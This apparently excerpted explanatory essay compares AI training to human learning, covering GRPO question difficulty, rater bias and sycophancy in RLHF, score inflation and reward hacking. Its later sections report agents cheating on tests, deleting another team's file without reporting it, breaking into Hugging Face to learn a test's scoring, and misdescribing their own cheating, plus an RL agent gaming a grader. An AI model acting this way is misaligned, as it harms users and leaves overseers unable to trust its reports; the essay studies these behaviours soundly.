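The benefits of spacing out study sessions don't carry over to AI training either. People forget during a gap, and recalling something they have half forgotten seems to strengthen the memory. A model's weights don't change while training is paused, so a developer gains nothing by waiting between sessions. A model forgets only when later training damages an earlier ability. Mixing subjects during training can reduce that damage, so developers, like teachers, have reason to mix their material.

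### Questions that produce no update

How hard a question is for the model determines whether GRPO can learn from it, because the attempts must receive different rewards. If the model passes with probability *p* and makes *N* independent attempts, they all pass with probability *p^N* and all fail with probability (1 − *p*)*^N*. The chance of no update is the sum:

P(all rewards equal) = p^N + (1 − p)^N

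With eight attempts, this gives:

| Pass rate | Chance that all eight score alike | Variance of the reward, p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 0.01 |
| 5% | 66% | 0.05 |
| 20% | 17% | 0.16 |
| 50% | 0.8% | 0.25 |
| 85% | 27% | 0.13 |
| 95% | 66% | 0.05 |

The last column gives the typical size of the squared advantages, which is also largest at 50%. Very easy questions are as useless as very hard ones. More attempts help. With 64, the chance of no update at a 5% pass rate falls to about 4%, but generating them takes eight times as much compute.

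People can learn at both of these extremes. Soderstrom and Bjork describe a 1929 experiment in which some participants kept studying word lists after they could already recall every word. Up to 28 days later, they remembered more than people who had stopped. GRPO learns nothing from more practice on a problem it always solves. At the other extreme, people asked to guess which word is paired with "whale" almost never guess "mammal", but if they then see the right answer, they remember it better than if they had never guessed. They learn from the failure because they are shown the answer, which a reward of 0 does not provide.

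Animals can learn before they receive any reward. In a 1930 experiment by Tolman and Honzik, rats wandered through a maze for ten days without finding food. When food appeared on the eleventh day, their errors soon fell to the level of rats that had been fed there from the start, so they had evidently already learned the layout. A model trained with GRPO would not change after ten days of zero rewards, although it could learn something if it were also trained to predict what it observes, as in feedback modeling.

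### The 85% rule

A well-known result seems to recommend easier questions. Wilson, Shenhav and colleagues (2019), in *The Eighty Five Percent Rule for Optimal Learning*, calculated that some learners improve fastest when they are right about 85% of the time. The learner in their calculation chooses between two options, such as whether dots on a screen are drifting left or right, then finds out which was correct and adjusts by gradient descent. Its accuracy is

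accuracy = Φ(βΔ)

where Δ is how easy the question is, β is the learner's precision, and Φ is the area under a standard bell curve up to that point. Training raises β. The amount by which a small increase in β improves accuracy is

slope = Δ · φ(βΔ)

where φ is the height of the bell curve. For a very hard question, Δ is close to zero and so is the slope. For a very easy one, φ is close to zero because the learner is nearly always right already. With β = 1, the slope is 0.18 at Δ = 0.5, 0.24 at Δ = 1 and 0.11 at Δ = 2. The maximum is always at βΔ = 1, which gives an accuracy of Φ(1), or 84%.

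The 85% rule does not conflict with the figure of 50% for GRPO. A learner that scores 50% on a task with two options is guessing, whereas a model that solves half of a set of open-ended maths problems knows a good deal. Wilson's learner also finds out the correct answer every time, so it can learn from a single trial, while GRPO needs a mixture of successes and failures. With eight attempts per problem and an 85% pass rate, every attempt would succeed in more than a quarter of GRPO's groups, and the model would learn nothing from those groups. Wilson and colleagues tested the rule on simulated neural networks, including models of how animals learn to see differences, and not on pupils.

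### Choosing problems for a model

Developers have tried several ways to avoid wasted groups. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) discards questions on which all attempts score alike and keeps sampling until the batch is filled with questions that have mixed results. Adding this step to its other changes raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 42% to 50%. That is a gain of only two or three problems out of 30, though the scores are averages over many attempts. *SPEED-RL* (Zhang, Arora and colleagues, 2025) saves computing power by first making a few attempts at each question, then making the full number only on questions of intermediate difficulty. Training reached the same accuracy two to six times faster.

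Choosing the hardest problems can also work. In *Hard Examples Are All You Need* (2025), Pikus, Tiwari and Ye trained models on equally large sets of easy, medium, hard or randomly chosen problems, and the hardest set led to the largest gains. This is compatible with the table above, because a problem's pass rate changes during training. The model soon gets every attempt at an easy problem right, and the problem stops being useful. A hard problem that the model solves occasionally at the start may reach a 50% pass rate later and stay useful for longer. A problem that it never solves remains useless for training, even if it would be valuable to learn.

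Teachers can help students with tasks in what the psychologist Lev Vygotsky called the zone of proximal development, meaning tasks that a child cannot yet do alone but can do with help. In plain GRPO, such a task produces no update, because the model works alone and every attempt fails. Critiques can supply the missing help, which probably explains the odd result for binary matrix puzzles. The model initially solved only 0.1% of them, so eight unaided attempts would all fail about 99% of the time. Training without critiques reached 12.5%, while even plain multi-turn training reached 95.0%. The critiques probably helped most by producing the first few successes that the procedure could reward.

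## Errors and biases of the people and models that grade

People who grade a chatbot's answers are often like students rating a teacher. A teacher who marks an essay normally knows the subject better than the pupil. But someone who asks ChatGPT about a tax rule and clicks thumbs-up may not know the right answer, and mostly reports how helpful the reply seemed a few seconds after reading it. The paid raters who compare answers for RLHF fall in between. They follow written guidelines, as examiners do, but they judge how well an answer would serve the person who asked.

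Research on marking therefore covers only some of what can go wrong with human feedback, and research on students' ratings of their lecturers covers much of the rest. Nearly all colleges in North America use such ratings to evaluate teaching, and the ratings can affect a lecturer's promotion and pay.

### Student ratings and later results

Some of the best evidence comes from the US Air Force Academy. *Does Professor Quality Matter?* (Carrell and West, 2010) used the records of 10,534 students who attended between 2000 and 2007. The academy randomly assigns students to professors in its required courses, so good students cannot seek out popular teachers. All introductory calculus classes have the same syllabus and exam, and the professors divide the marking by question, so a lenient professor cannot raise the grades of just their own class. Students must then take further courses that depend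 on calculus, including several in engineering.

Carrell and West calculated each calculus professor's value added, both in calculus and in later courses, meaning how much better or worse the students did than their earlier test scores and other characteristics predicted. Professors with higher student ratings tended to have students who did better in calculus (a correlation of 0.36) but worse in the later courses (−0.31). The professor who ranked last for later results ranked sixth in student ratings.

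Carrell and West suspect that some professors taught closely to the exam, which they could see in advance, while more experienced ones covered the material more broadly. In *Do the Best Teachers Get the Best Ratings?*, Kornell and Hausman (2016) suggest that the better teachers made their courses harder in useful ways, for example by mixing types of problem, which lowers students' scores and confidence during practice. Both explanations are guesses about what happened in the lessons. But Kornell and Hausman also describe a study by Braga and colleagues at Bocconi University in Italy, which also used random assignment and found much the same pattern among about 1,200 students of management, economics and law.

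A professor one standard deviation better than average raised calculus scores by only about 0.6 percentage points, so a university that promotes the wrong calculus professor because of ratings probably does little harm to any one student.

Most other studies measure learning only at the end of the same course, by comparing classes with different teachers but the same final exam. In 1981 Peter Cohen pooled such studies and found a correlation of 0.43 between a class's rating of its teacher and its exam results. Dennis Clayson's estimate in 2009 was 0.13. *Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness* (Uttl, White and Gonzalez, 2017) collected 97 studies and found a correlation of 0.23, which fell to 0.12 after correcting for small-study bias. In the 34 studies that adjusted for students' earlier knowledge or ability, the corrected figure was −0.06, with an interval from −0.17 to 0.07.

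The correction makes such a difference because many of the studies compared ten classes or fewer. With eight classes, a correlation has to exceed about 0.7 to be statistically significant, so if journals prefer significant results, the small studies they publish will tend to report large correlations. One study of five classes found an average correlation of 0.85 across its rating questions, while the largest study, with 190 classes, found 0.04.

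Defenders of student ratings dispute the conclusion that the ratings are worthless. Benton and Li (2019), in *Judging the Credibility of Quantitative Student Ratings of Instruction Research*, object that Carrell and West gave no evidence for their opening remark that professors can raise their ratings by inflating grades or cutting content. The criticism is fair, but it does not affect the random assignment or the results. Benton and Li, whose employer produces rating forms, also cite a study in which students who rated their own progress higher also tended to get higher marks on four of five exams. That study compared students within one course. It suggests that students have some idea of how much they know, but it does not show that they can tell which of two teachers would teach them more.

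Benton and Ryalls (2016), in *Challenging Misconceptions About Student Ratings of Instruction*, defend ratings more modestly, arguing that students see the teaching first-hand, many times, and that universities should combine their ratings with other evidence. Ryalls (2016), in *From Futile Reviews to Meaningful Student Feedback*, would let ratings count for at most 30% to 50% of an evaluation. Kornell and Hausman would also keep them, but Uttl and colleagues suggest that universities may want to abandon them as a measure of teaching. The University of Toronto's *Renewed Validation Study* (2025) treats its course surveys as reports of students' learning experience, not as a measure of teaching quality. That seems the most sensible reading, and it also suits the thumbs-up button, because a click is good evidence that a user liked an answer but much weaker evidence that the answer was right.

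### Length, style and halo effects

Examiners are supposed to judge only the quality of the work, but other features also sway them. In 2005 Les Perelman of MIT looked at sample essays the College Board had released for the SAT, the American college admission test. He concluded that someone who graded them by length, without reading them, would be right over 90% of the time. This doesn't prove that the markers were biased, because pupils with more to say write more.

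Reward models have a similar bias toward length. In 2023 Prasann Singhal and colleagues found that longer answers accounted for much of the reward gained in RLHF. When they rewarded length alone, they still got most of RLHF's improvement in their tests, though those tests used AI judges, which may also favor long answers. In 2024 Yann Dubois and colleagues told one GPT-4 model to be either brief or wordy and had an AI judge compare its answers with a fixed set. The model won 22.9% of the comparisons when brief and 64.3% when wordy. A statistical correction for length narrowed the range to 41.9–51.6%. Since the same model wrote both sets of answers, this is better evidence of bias than Perelman's correlation, although the brief answers may also have left out useful details.

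A fluent style can mislead people about content. In a 2013 experiment by Shana Carpenter and colleagues, students watched a speaker deliver the same short lecture script either smoothly or haltingly. Those who saw the smooth version expected to remember about twice as much as those who saw the halting one, but both groups remembered about the same amount. In 2023, Tom Hosking and colleagues found that people rating AI answers noticed fewer factual errors when the tone was more assertive.

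A halo effect occurs when an impression of one quality influences the judgment of another. *Why so Few, Still?* describes students who thought their instructors were better organised when the class met in an upgraded classroom. *Perceptions and attitudes of medical students towards student evaluation of teaching* reports that handing out chocolate cookies has also had a significant effect on ratings. An examiner can reduce the problem by marking accuracy and style separately. A standard reward model outputs a single score, so if a friendly tone and a correct fact both raise it, the training procedure cannot separate their effects.

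Markers also disagree with one another. In 1961 Paul Diederich and colleagues asked 53 readers from several professions to grade 300 student essays on a nine-point scale, without telling them what to look for, and 94% of the essays received at least seven different grades. OpenAI reported that the raters it selected and trained for InstructGPT agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

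Disagreement among graders is a bigger problem for a pupil than for a model. A single strict marker can decide a pupil's grade, but a reward model learns from tens of thousands of comparisons, so random errors largely cancel out. A bias that most raters share does not. If raters lean 55 to 45 towards agreeable answers, 10,000 comparisons will measure that lean with a standard error of half a percentage point, and more ratings of the same kind will only make the reward model learn it more precisely.

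### How a slight lean becomes a rule

Solving the rule that links a reward model's scores to people's choices gives the lead that A's score must have over B's:

r_A − r_B = ln(P / (1 − P)), where P is the probability that people prefer A to B

Suppose two answers, A and B, are equally accurate and clear, but only A agrees with the user's opinion, and raters choose A 55% of the time. To predict this, the reward model must score A higher than B by ln(0.55/0.45) ≈ 0.20.

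Reinforcement learning then looks for the policy with the highest average reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the original policy. If β is the weight of the penalty, the best policy is

π(answer) ∝ π₀(answer) × e^(r/β)

where π₀ is the original policy. With β = 0.1, the lead of 0.20 multiplies the odds of A over B by e^(0.20/0.1) ≈ 7.4. If the original model gave the two answers equally often, it will now give A about 88% of the time and B about 12%. This table shows how often the model gives A, from the same even start:

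| Raters who choose A | Reward gap | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.04 | 51% | 60% | 69% |
| 55% | 0.20 | 55% | 88% | 98% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 60% | 98% | over 99.9% |

With β = 1, the model copies the raters' split, and with a weaker penalty (smaller β) it exaggerates that split. The formula describes the end point of ideal training, and a real run may stop well before that.

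Amplification is useful when the raters are right. If 60% of them prefer a correct answer to a mistake that agrees with the user, the same arithmetic makes the model correct 98% of the time. The result also depends on the original policy. A model that agreed with a false claim only 1% of the time would do so about 7% of the time with the gap of 0.20, because multiplying small odds by 7.4 still leaves them small. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) points out that a model that is confident of the facts whatever the user believes is therefore largely protected from this effect.

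They also show that a majority preference is not enough to predict what training will do. Suppose a model can correct a user's mistake with one answer or endorse it with ten others. Before training, it gives the correction half the time and splits the other half evenly among the ten endorsements. Raters prefer each of nine endorsements to the correction 55% of the time, but the tenth is so blatantly wrong that they prefer it only 5% of the time. Relative to the correction, the nine each score +0.20 and the tenth scores −2.94, so the ten endorsements average −0.11. Under a very heavy penalty (β = 10), the model would endorse the mistake slightly less often than before. With β = 0.1, it would endorse it about 87% of the time, because training drops the blatant answer and keeps the nine plausible ones.

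Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour answers that endorse a user's mistake. They took factual questions and added a user who suggested a wrong answer or doubted the model's first reply. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with the reward models. The endorsements scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers increased sycophancy on the prompts where the reward model favoured endorsement and reduced it on the others.

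### From biased comparisons to a withdrawn update

Researchers noticed sycophancy before ChatGPT's release. In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues found that larger language models more often repeated the answer that a user preferred. A year later Mrinank Sharma and colleagues studied five AI assistants. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes how they looked for answers that matched users' views, shifted on factual matters because of what users said, or copied users' mistakes. They also examined existing comparisons by human raters. The raters were more likely to prefer answers that fitted the user's beliefs, even after the researchers allowed for truthfulness and other qualities. This correlation linked sycophancy to the raters but did not show how much of it came from their ratings.

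The best-known case is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) says that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

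Before OpenAI released the update, the automatic test results looked good, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI decided to trust the users' reactions. It finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

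*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's forum, quotes the company's first explanation, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". This resembles the result at the Air Force Academy, where end-of-course ratings favoured teachers whose students later did worse. But OpenAI changed several things at once and did not publish a comparison without the click-based reward, so we can't tell how much of the sycophancy that reward caused.

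More recent research shows why training on users' approval is risky. In March 2026, Myra Cheng and colleagues reported in *Science* that AI models endorsed people's actions in personal conflicts about 50% more often than other people did. In their experiments, sycophantic replies made participants less willing to repair the conflict, but they rated those replies as better and trusted the model more. A developer who trained on these ratings would reward the harmful replies.

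Sycophancy can also arise without ratings. Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues reported in *Nature* in April 2026 that training models to sound warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. They trained the models to imitate warm answers, with no reward from raters. Sycophancy is not inevitable, though. In Huang and Zhang's tests, Claude Opus 5 did not change its moral judgments at all when users stated the opposite opinion, but the tests do not show which part of its training was responsible.

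Biased marks mislead human learners too. A student who finds that an examiner likes long essays will probably pad the next one, and a lecturer who needs good ratings may set an easier exam. But a lecturer has other reasons to teach well, and colleagues who may object if the exam becomes trivial. The formula that updates a model contains only the reward and the penalty, so a bias of five percentage points can become the model's usual behaviour. That behaviour can also affect more people, because millions may be talking to the same model, whereas a university has many lecturers with different habits.

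### Better questions, better raters and checkable answers

Much of this is avoidable. Diederich's readers disagreed so widely partly because nobody had given them criteria. Exam boards now train their markers and give them rubrics, which list what an answer must contain to earn each mark. Developers can do the same, and they can ask one rater whether a response's claims are true and another whether its tone is pleasant, then give truth more weight.

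Better questions also improve students' judgments. *Capturing the subject-specific quality of mathematics instruction* found that students' ratings of their own learning and understanding predicted how much maths they learned, even after allowing for their interest, general ability and earlier knowledge. Asking such specific questions may work better than asking whether the teacher was good.

A model trained on marks given with a good rubric may not learn the rubric. Condor and Pardos, in *Auditing an Automatic Grading Model with deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested a model that graded middle-school pupils' explanations of why a full glass and an empty one make different sounds when tapped. Subject experts had marked the training answers with a detailed rubric, and the model's grades agreed well with theirs (a weighted kappa of 0.79, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Yet the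 model gave answers higher grades after a second program added the phrase "sound is more dense", sometimes several times, even though the rubric lists this as a typical misunderstanding. The model had apparently learned to associate words like "dense" with good answers.

Verifiable rewards come from a program that checks the answer, so they avoid raters and their biases. If the program rewards a model for agreeing with a mistake, Shapira and colleagues would treat that as a fault in the check, which developers can repair. But a program cannot check answers to the questions on which sycophancy may do the most harm, such as whether to leave a job or whether a friend behaved badly.

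For those questions, developers can try to correct the reward. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a fixed amount whenever an answer endorses a user's false belief, just enough that training does not increase such endorsements. In the example with two equally good answers, subtracting 0.20 from A would restore the even split. They proved that this correction changes the trained policy as little as possible, but did not train a model with it. In 2024, Henry Papadatos and Rachel Freedman reduced sycophancy by using a reward with a similar penalty to choose among finished answers. The method needs a reliable way to detect agreement, which is difficult when a user only hints at an opinion. It also has to recognise when the user is wrong, or the model will learn to contradict people who are right.

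Shapira and colleagues conjecture that a reward model will be more sycophantic if the people who write the prompts also rate the answers, since someone with a false belief will tend to prefer an answer that agrees with it. Developers can avoid this and still use human feedback by having other people rate the answers. But when the feedback is users' clicks, the raters are always the people who wrote the prompts.

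OpenAI's remedies after April 2025 were mostly changes to testing. It added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to let behaviour problems block a release even when users' reactions look good. This gives expert testers' doubts more weight, much as a university might set a colleague's observation of a lesson against the student ratings.

Developers can also delay the rating until people know how the advice turned out, as Carrell and West did by looking at later courses. In 2025 Kaiqu Liang and colleagues tried this with AI shopping assistants. They trained some assistants on ratings given right after the conversation, and others on ratings given after the rater had seen a simulation of what happened after the purchase, such as whether the product had the feature the customer wanted. The second group was better at helping customers get what they needed. A simulated purchase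 is much simpler than a career decision, though, and a developer who waited for real outcomes might wait years.

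## Gaming the grading

A grader that judges ordinary work well can become unreliable once something important depends on its marks. In the 1970s the psychologist Donald Campbell argued that the more people use a number to make decisions, the more it gets corrupted and the more it distorts the activity it is meant to monitor. One of his examples was a teaching scheme in Texarkana that paid contractors according to how much pupils' test scores rose. The contractors taught pupils the answers to questions on the final test.

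This became known as Campbell's law. AI researchers more often cite Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down when governments use them for control. In its popular version, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Neither law predicts how quickly or how badly a measure will fail, but research on school tests gives some idea.

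### How test scores inflate

*Adapting Educational Measurement to the Demands of Test-Based Accountability* (Koretz, 2015) sorts schools' responses to pressure for higher scores by their effect on learning. Teachers can spend more time teaching, work harder or find better methods, all of which probably help pupils learn more. They can shift time towards the material the test covers, which Koretz calls reallocation. They can also cheat, or coach pupils to exploit incidental features of the test, such as the format of its questions.

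Reallocation, or moving teaching time to tested material, can inflate scores without trickery. Suppose a maths course has five equally important topics, the test covers the same three every year, and pupils know 60% of each topic. If the school moves time to the tested topics, pupils may then know 75% of each of those and 45% of each of the others. The average score rises from 60% to 75%, but knowledge of the whole course rises only from 60% to 63%. The score on each topic is accurate, but the average overstates the gain across the course because the three tested topics are no longer a fair sample of all five.

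Coaching can make even a score on a single topic misleading. One New York standard required seventh-graders to compare numbers in scientific notation. Over four years, four of the five questions on it asked which of four numbers was largest. Pupils who didn't know what an exponent is could answer these if a teacher told them to pick the number with the largest exponent and, if two numbers shared it, the one with the larger coefficient.

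Both methods work because tests cover little of the subject and are predictable. Over three years, New York's eighth-grade maths test covered only 58% of the state's standards. Koretz also cites a finding that pupils' scores rose more on questions about material that had carried many marks in earlier years.

To measure inflation, researchers compare gains on the high-stakes test with gains on an audit test, which covers similar material but has few or no consequences for schools. In the United States, the audit test is usually the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which the government gives to samples of pupils. Koretz reports such a comparison for Kentucky, and Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000), in *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, made one for Texas. These are the gains in standard deviations:

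| Fourth-grade reading | Gain on state test | Gain on NAEP |
|---|---|---|
| Kentucky, first two years of its programme | about 0.75 | none |
| Texas, 1994 to 1998, by racial group | 0.31 to 0.49 | 0.13 to 0.15 |

Critics of audit tests object that pupils have little reason to try hard when nothing depends on the result. Klein and colleagues answer that this should lower NAEP scores by about the same amount every year, so it should not hide a gain. A difference in the skills tested is a less likely explanation for the gap between the two tests, because Kentucky's legislature had required the state test to follow NAEP's content. Kentucky's test consisted mostly of written answers and practical tasks, so avoiding multiple choice does not prevent score inflation.

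Some of the improvement in Texas was real. Fourth-graders' NAEP scores in maths rose by 0.25 to 0.43 between 1992 and 1996, considerably more than in the country as a whole. Earlier in 2000, another team at RAND, the research institute that published the Texas comparison, had praised the state's NAEP results. Pupils in Texas may have learned more than pupils elsewhere even though the state test exaggerated how much, so the two reports could both be right, although Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* treats them as conflicting.

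Score inflation can also hide inequality. On the Texas reading test, black and Hispanic pupils gained more than white pupils, but on NAEP the groups' gains were almost the same. Koretz writes in *A Realistic Perspective on High-Stakes Testing* (Education Next) that inflation and bad test preparation seem to affect disadvantaged pupils more, although research on this is limited. Officials who rely on the state test may therefore believe they have narrowed a gap when they have not.

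### Cheating teachers and pupils who game software

Outright cheating is harder to measure because cheaters hide it. In 2003 the economists Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt looked for two signs of it in test records from Chicago's public schools. One was a class whose scores jumped one year and fell back the next, since pupils who have really learned something should keep most of it. The other was an unlikely pattern of answers, such as many pupils answering a run of consecutive questions identically. They estimated that teachers or administrators cheated seriously in at least 4–5% of elementary classrooms each year, and that fairly small changes in incentives strongly affected the rate.

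The school system then retested over a hundred classes under close supervision so that the researchers could check their method. Scores in the suspected classes fell by more than a grade level on average, while classes that had made large gains without suspicious answers kept nearly all of those gains.

Pupils also exploit graders, including automatic ones. In 2004 Ryan Baker and colleagues observed 70 pupils using software that taught maths. Some of them "gamed the system" by asking for hints until the program gave them the answer, or by trying one answer after another. Gaming took up about 3% of the observed time, and observers saw about a quarter of the pupils do it. Its correlation with scores on a later test was −0.38, stronger than for any other kind of off-task behaviour, including chatting, which took up more time. Pupils who often gamed the system did worse than others who had started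 with similar knowledge. This does not prove that gaming was the cause, because struggling pupils may both game more and learn less.

Making gaming harder does not necessarily improve learning. In a 2005 study, Charles Murray and Kurt VanLehn delayed hints by ten seconds and advised pupils to ask only when they needed help. Pupils asked for fewer hints, but their overall performance did not change. A larger experiment, *Effect of Gamification on Gamers*, randomly assigned seventh-graders to two algebra games or two versions of ordinary exercise software. One game helped pupils whether or not they tended to game the system, while the other harmed those who did. Withholding hints and feedback until the end of each problem set may have helped pupils who gamed the system, but this result is uncertain.

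Later research links gaming more to frustration and confusion than to a lack of interest, so clearer exercises, as well as stricter controls, may reduce it.

### Reward hacking in the same terms

In model training, the true goal is what the developers want, and a proxy is the measurable substitute that earns the reward. A unit test is a proxy for working software, and a reward model's score is a proxy for a good answer. Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. Koretz's categories fit models fairly well:

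| Category | In a school | In model training |
|---|---|---|
| Real improvement | Better lessons help pupils understand percentages | The model learns a method that also solves new problems |
| Reallocation | Tested topics replace untested ones | Answers become more accurate but harder to read, because the reward ignores readability |
| Coaching | Pupils learn to spot key words in questions | The model pads its answers because the reward model favours length |
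| Cheating | A teacher changes answer sheets | A coding agent alters the tests instead of repairing the program |

DeepSeek's R1-Zero is an example of reallocation. It earned rewards only for correct answers and the required format, and its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages. Sycophancy is mostly coaching, because agreeing with users exploits a bias in the people who rate answers. Riding in circles to collect a bonus, as the simulated cyclist did, is also mostly coaching.

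Reallocation has a different cause in models. A school that spends more hours on fractions has fewer left for geometry, but weight updates don't divide a fixed number of hours among subjects. Qualities that the reward doesn't measure can get worse because nothing in the update preserves them, especially if losing them makes a high reward easier to get.

The line between coaching and cheating is also less clear in training. School rules allow a trick for comparing exponents but forbid changing an answer sheet. If a model did the equivalent of either and the check missed it, the reward in the GRPO formula would be 1 in both cases.

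### Why more optimization can make answers worse

In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured what happens when a language model is trained for too long against a proxy for quality. Having people judge every answer would have cost too much, so they used one large reward model in place of human judges and treated its scores as the true quality. They trained smaller reward models on labels from the large one, optimized language models against these proxies, and tracked both the proxy scores and the large model's scores.

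The proxy score kept rising, while true quality rose at first, levelled off and then fell. They described this with two curves, one for choosing the best of *n* answers and one for reinforcement learning:

best of *n*: true quality = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: true quality = d(α − β ln d)

Here *d* is the distance from the original model, measured as the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The number α sets how quickly quality improves at first, and β how quickly the proxy's flaws begin to outweigh the improvement. When choosing the best of *n* answers, *d* is approximately √(ln n − (n − 1)/n). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.3, the first curve gives:

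| Answers to choose from | Distance *d* | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.80 |
| 40 | 1.65 | 0.83 |
| 256 | 2.13 | 0.77 |
| 4,096 | 2.71 | 0.51 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.16 |

Quality peaks at d = α/(2β) = 1.67, and most of the improvement is gone when there are 60,000 answers to choose from. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models trained on more comparisons allowed more optimization before quality fell.

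Random marking errors alone would not necessarily produce this fall. Suppose a proxy score is true quality plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves with the same spread. An answer that scores 2 points above average is then, on average, 1 point above average in true quality, and one that scores 6 points above is 3 points above. The score overstates the gain, but picking the highest-scoring answer still helps. Quality falls when some answers get very high scores mostly because of flaws in the grader, since a longer search finds more of them.

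In 2024 Rafael Rafailov and colleagues found a similar rise and fall in methods that train directly on preference pairs, with no separate reward model. Combining several reward models helps, because they may not all overrate the same answer. But in 2023 Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found that this reduced reward hacking without eliminating it, since all the models could make the same mistakes.

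### A grader that agreed with the experts

The automatic grader described earlier, which marked pupils' explanations of the sounds made by full and empty glasses, agreed well with experts but was easy to exploit. Condor and Pardos trained a second model, an RL agent, to edit pupils' answers until the grader gave them a high mark. The agent could add a ready-made phrase to the beginning or end of an answer, or delete a fifth of it, and could make up to eight edits. After each edit, its reward was

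reward = 3 × (new expected grade − old expected grade) − 1

The grader gives each possible grade a probability, and the expected grade is the average of the grades weighted by those probabilities. Subtracting 1 for every edit encouraged the agent to reach a high grade in few edits.

In one experiment, the agent could add only ten useful phrases from the experts' rubric, such as "water has more mass". It usually reached the target, but in 26% of its best sequences of edits it added the same phrase more than once. One answer contained "water has more mass" four times. Repeating a correct fact shows no further understanding, but it raised the grade.

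In another experiment, all ten phrases were unhelpful or wrong. The agent still got high marks, and in its best sequences 84% of its edits added the mistaken phrase "sound is more dense". When both the useful and the unhelpful phrases were available, about 90% of the edits in its best sequences used the useful ones, but nothing discouraged it from using wrong phrases that also raised the grade.

Agreement with human markers on ordinary answers could not have ruled out this weakness. Suppose one pupil in 1,000 writes a phrase that fools a grader. A check on 200 answers would then have an 82% chance (0.999²⁰⁰) of including no such phrase. This agent made 75,000 edits in each training run, so at the same rate it would write the phrase about 75 times per run, and training would make the phrase more common after each success.

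The experiment used one science question and a small, older type of language model, and Condor and Pardos chose the phrases themselves. It is therefore weak evidence of how often modern graders fail, but good evidence that a grader can get very different results on a test for agreement and a test against an optimizer.

### How often current models cheat

Cheating rates now vary enormously between models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests launched in December 2026 by an AI security startup, measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. It reports the average share of runs with cheating over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, and InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) give further figures from the same test:

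| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. The agent had reached its stated goal, but in a way its user would not have wanted.

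According to Faisal, the test repeated each variant of a scenario five times. If each scenario had only one variant, each model would have 125 runs, and a rate of 0.8% would mean it cheated in one of them. Small differences near the top of the table may be due to chance, but the difference between 0.8% and 62.8% is not. Google's three models also differ too much for the developer alone to explain the rates.

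Tests of hacking skill can produce more cheating than ordinary tasks like these. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks and reviewed every attempt. Without a warning against cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% honestly, so 37% of the passes involved cheating. In some cases, a model had found a published solution online. Using the pass rate to measure skill would repeat the mistake of officials who trusted the Texas reading scores.

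In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR concluded that they did this mainly to find out how the test was scored.

A model's capability does not seem to determine how much it cheats. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that every model it examined tried to cheat at some point, and that cheating rates showed no clear trend with capability. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives GPT-5.4's rate as 14.1%. AISI thinks that training techniques, including those meant to make a model behave well, have a large effect on how much it cheats.

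None of these tests rewards the agents or changes their weights, so they measure habits the models already have. The models could plausibly have learned those habits from training that rewarded shortcuts, but the cheating rates alone cannot show where the habits came from.

### Whether a model recognizes that it is cheating

A teacher who changes an answer sheet knows the rule and hopes not to be caught. We cannot assume the same of a model, and the evidence is mixed. When AISI asked models about attempts in which they had cheated, the models did not reliably admit to their actions, and they described those actions as wrong less than half the time. They often described a forbidden action as allowed, which AISI thinks may sometimes be a genuine misunderstanding.

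AISI also read the reasoning that models wrote while they worked. Often it didn't mention the cheating. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, decides how much reasoning to write for each action and rarely wrote any for the actions that counted as cheating. In other cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. In 2025 METR had found that OpenAI's o3 could also clearly recognise its cheating. After o3 cheated on a task, METR asked it ten times whether its behaviour matched what the user wanted, and it answered no every time.

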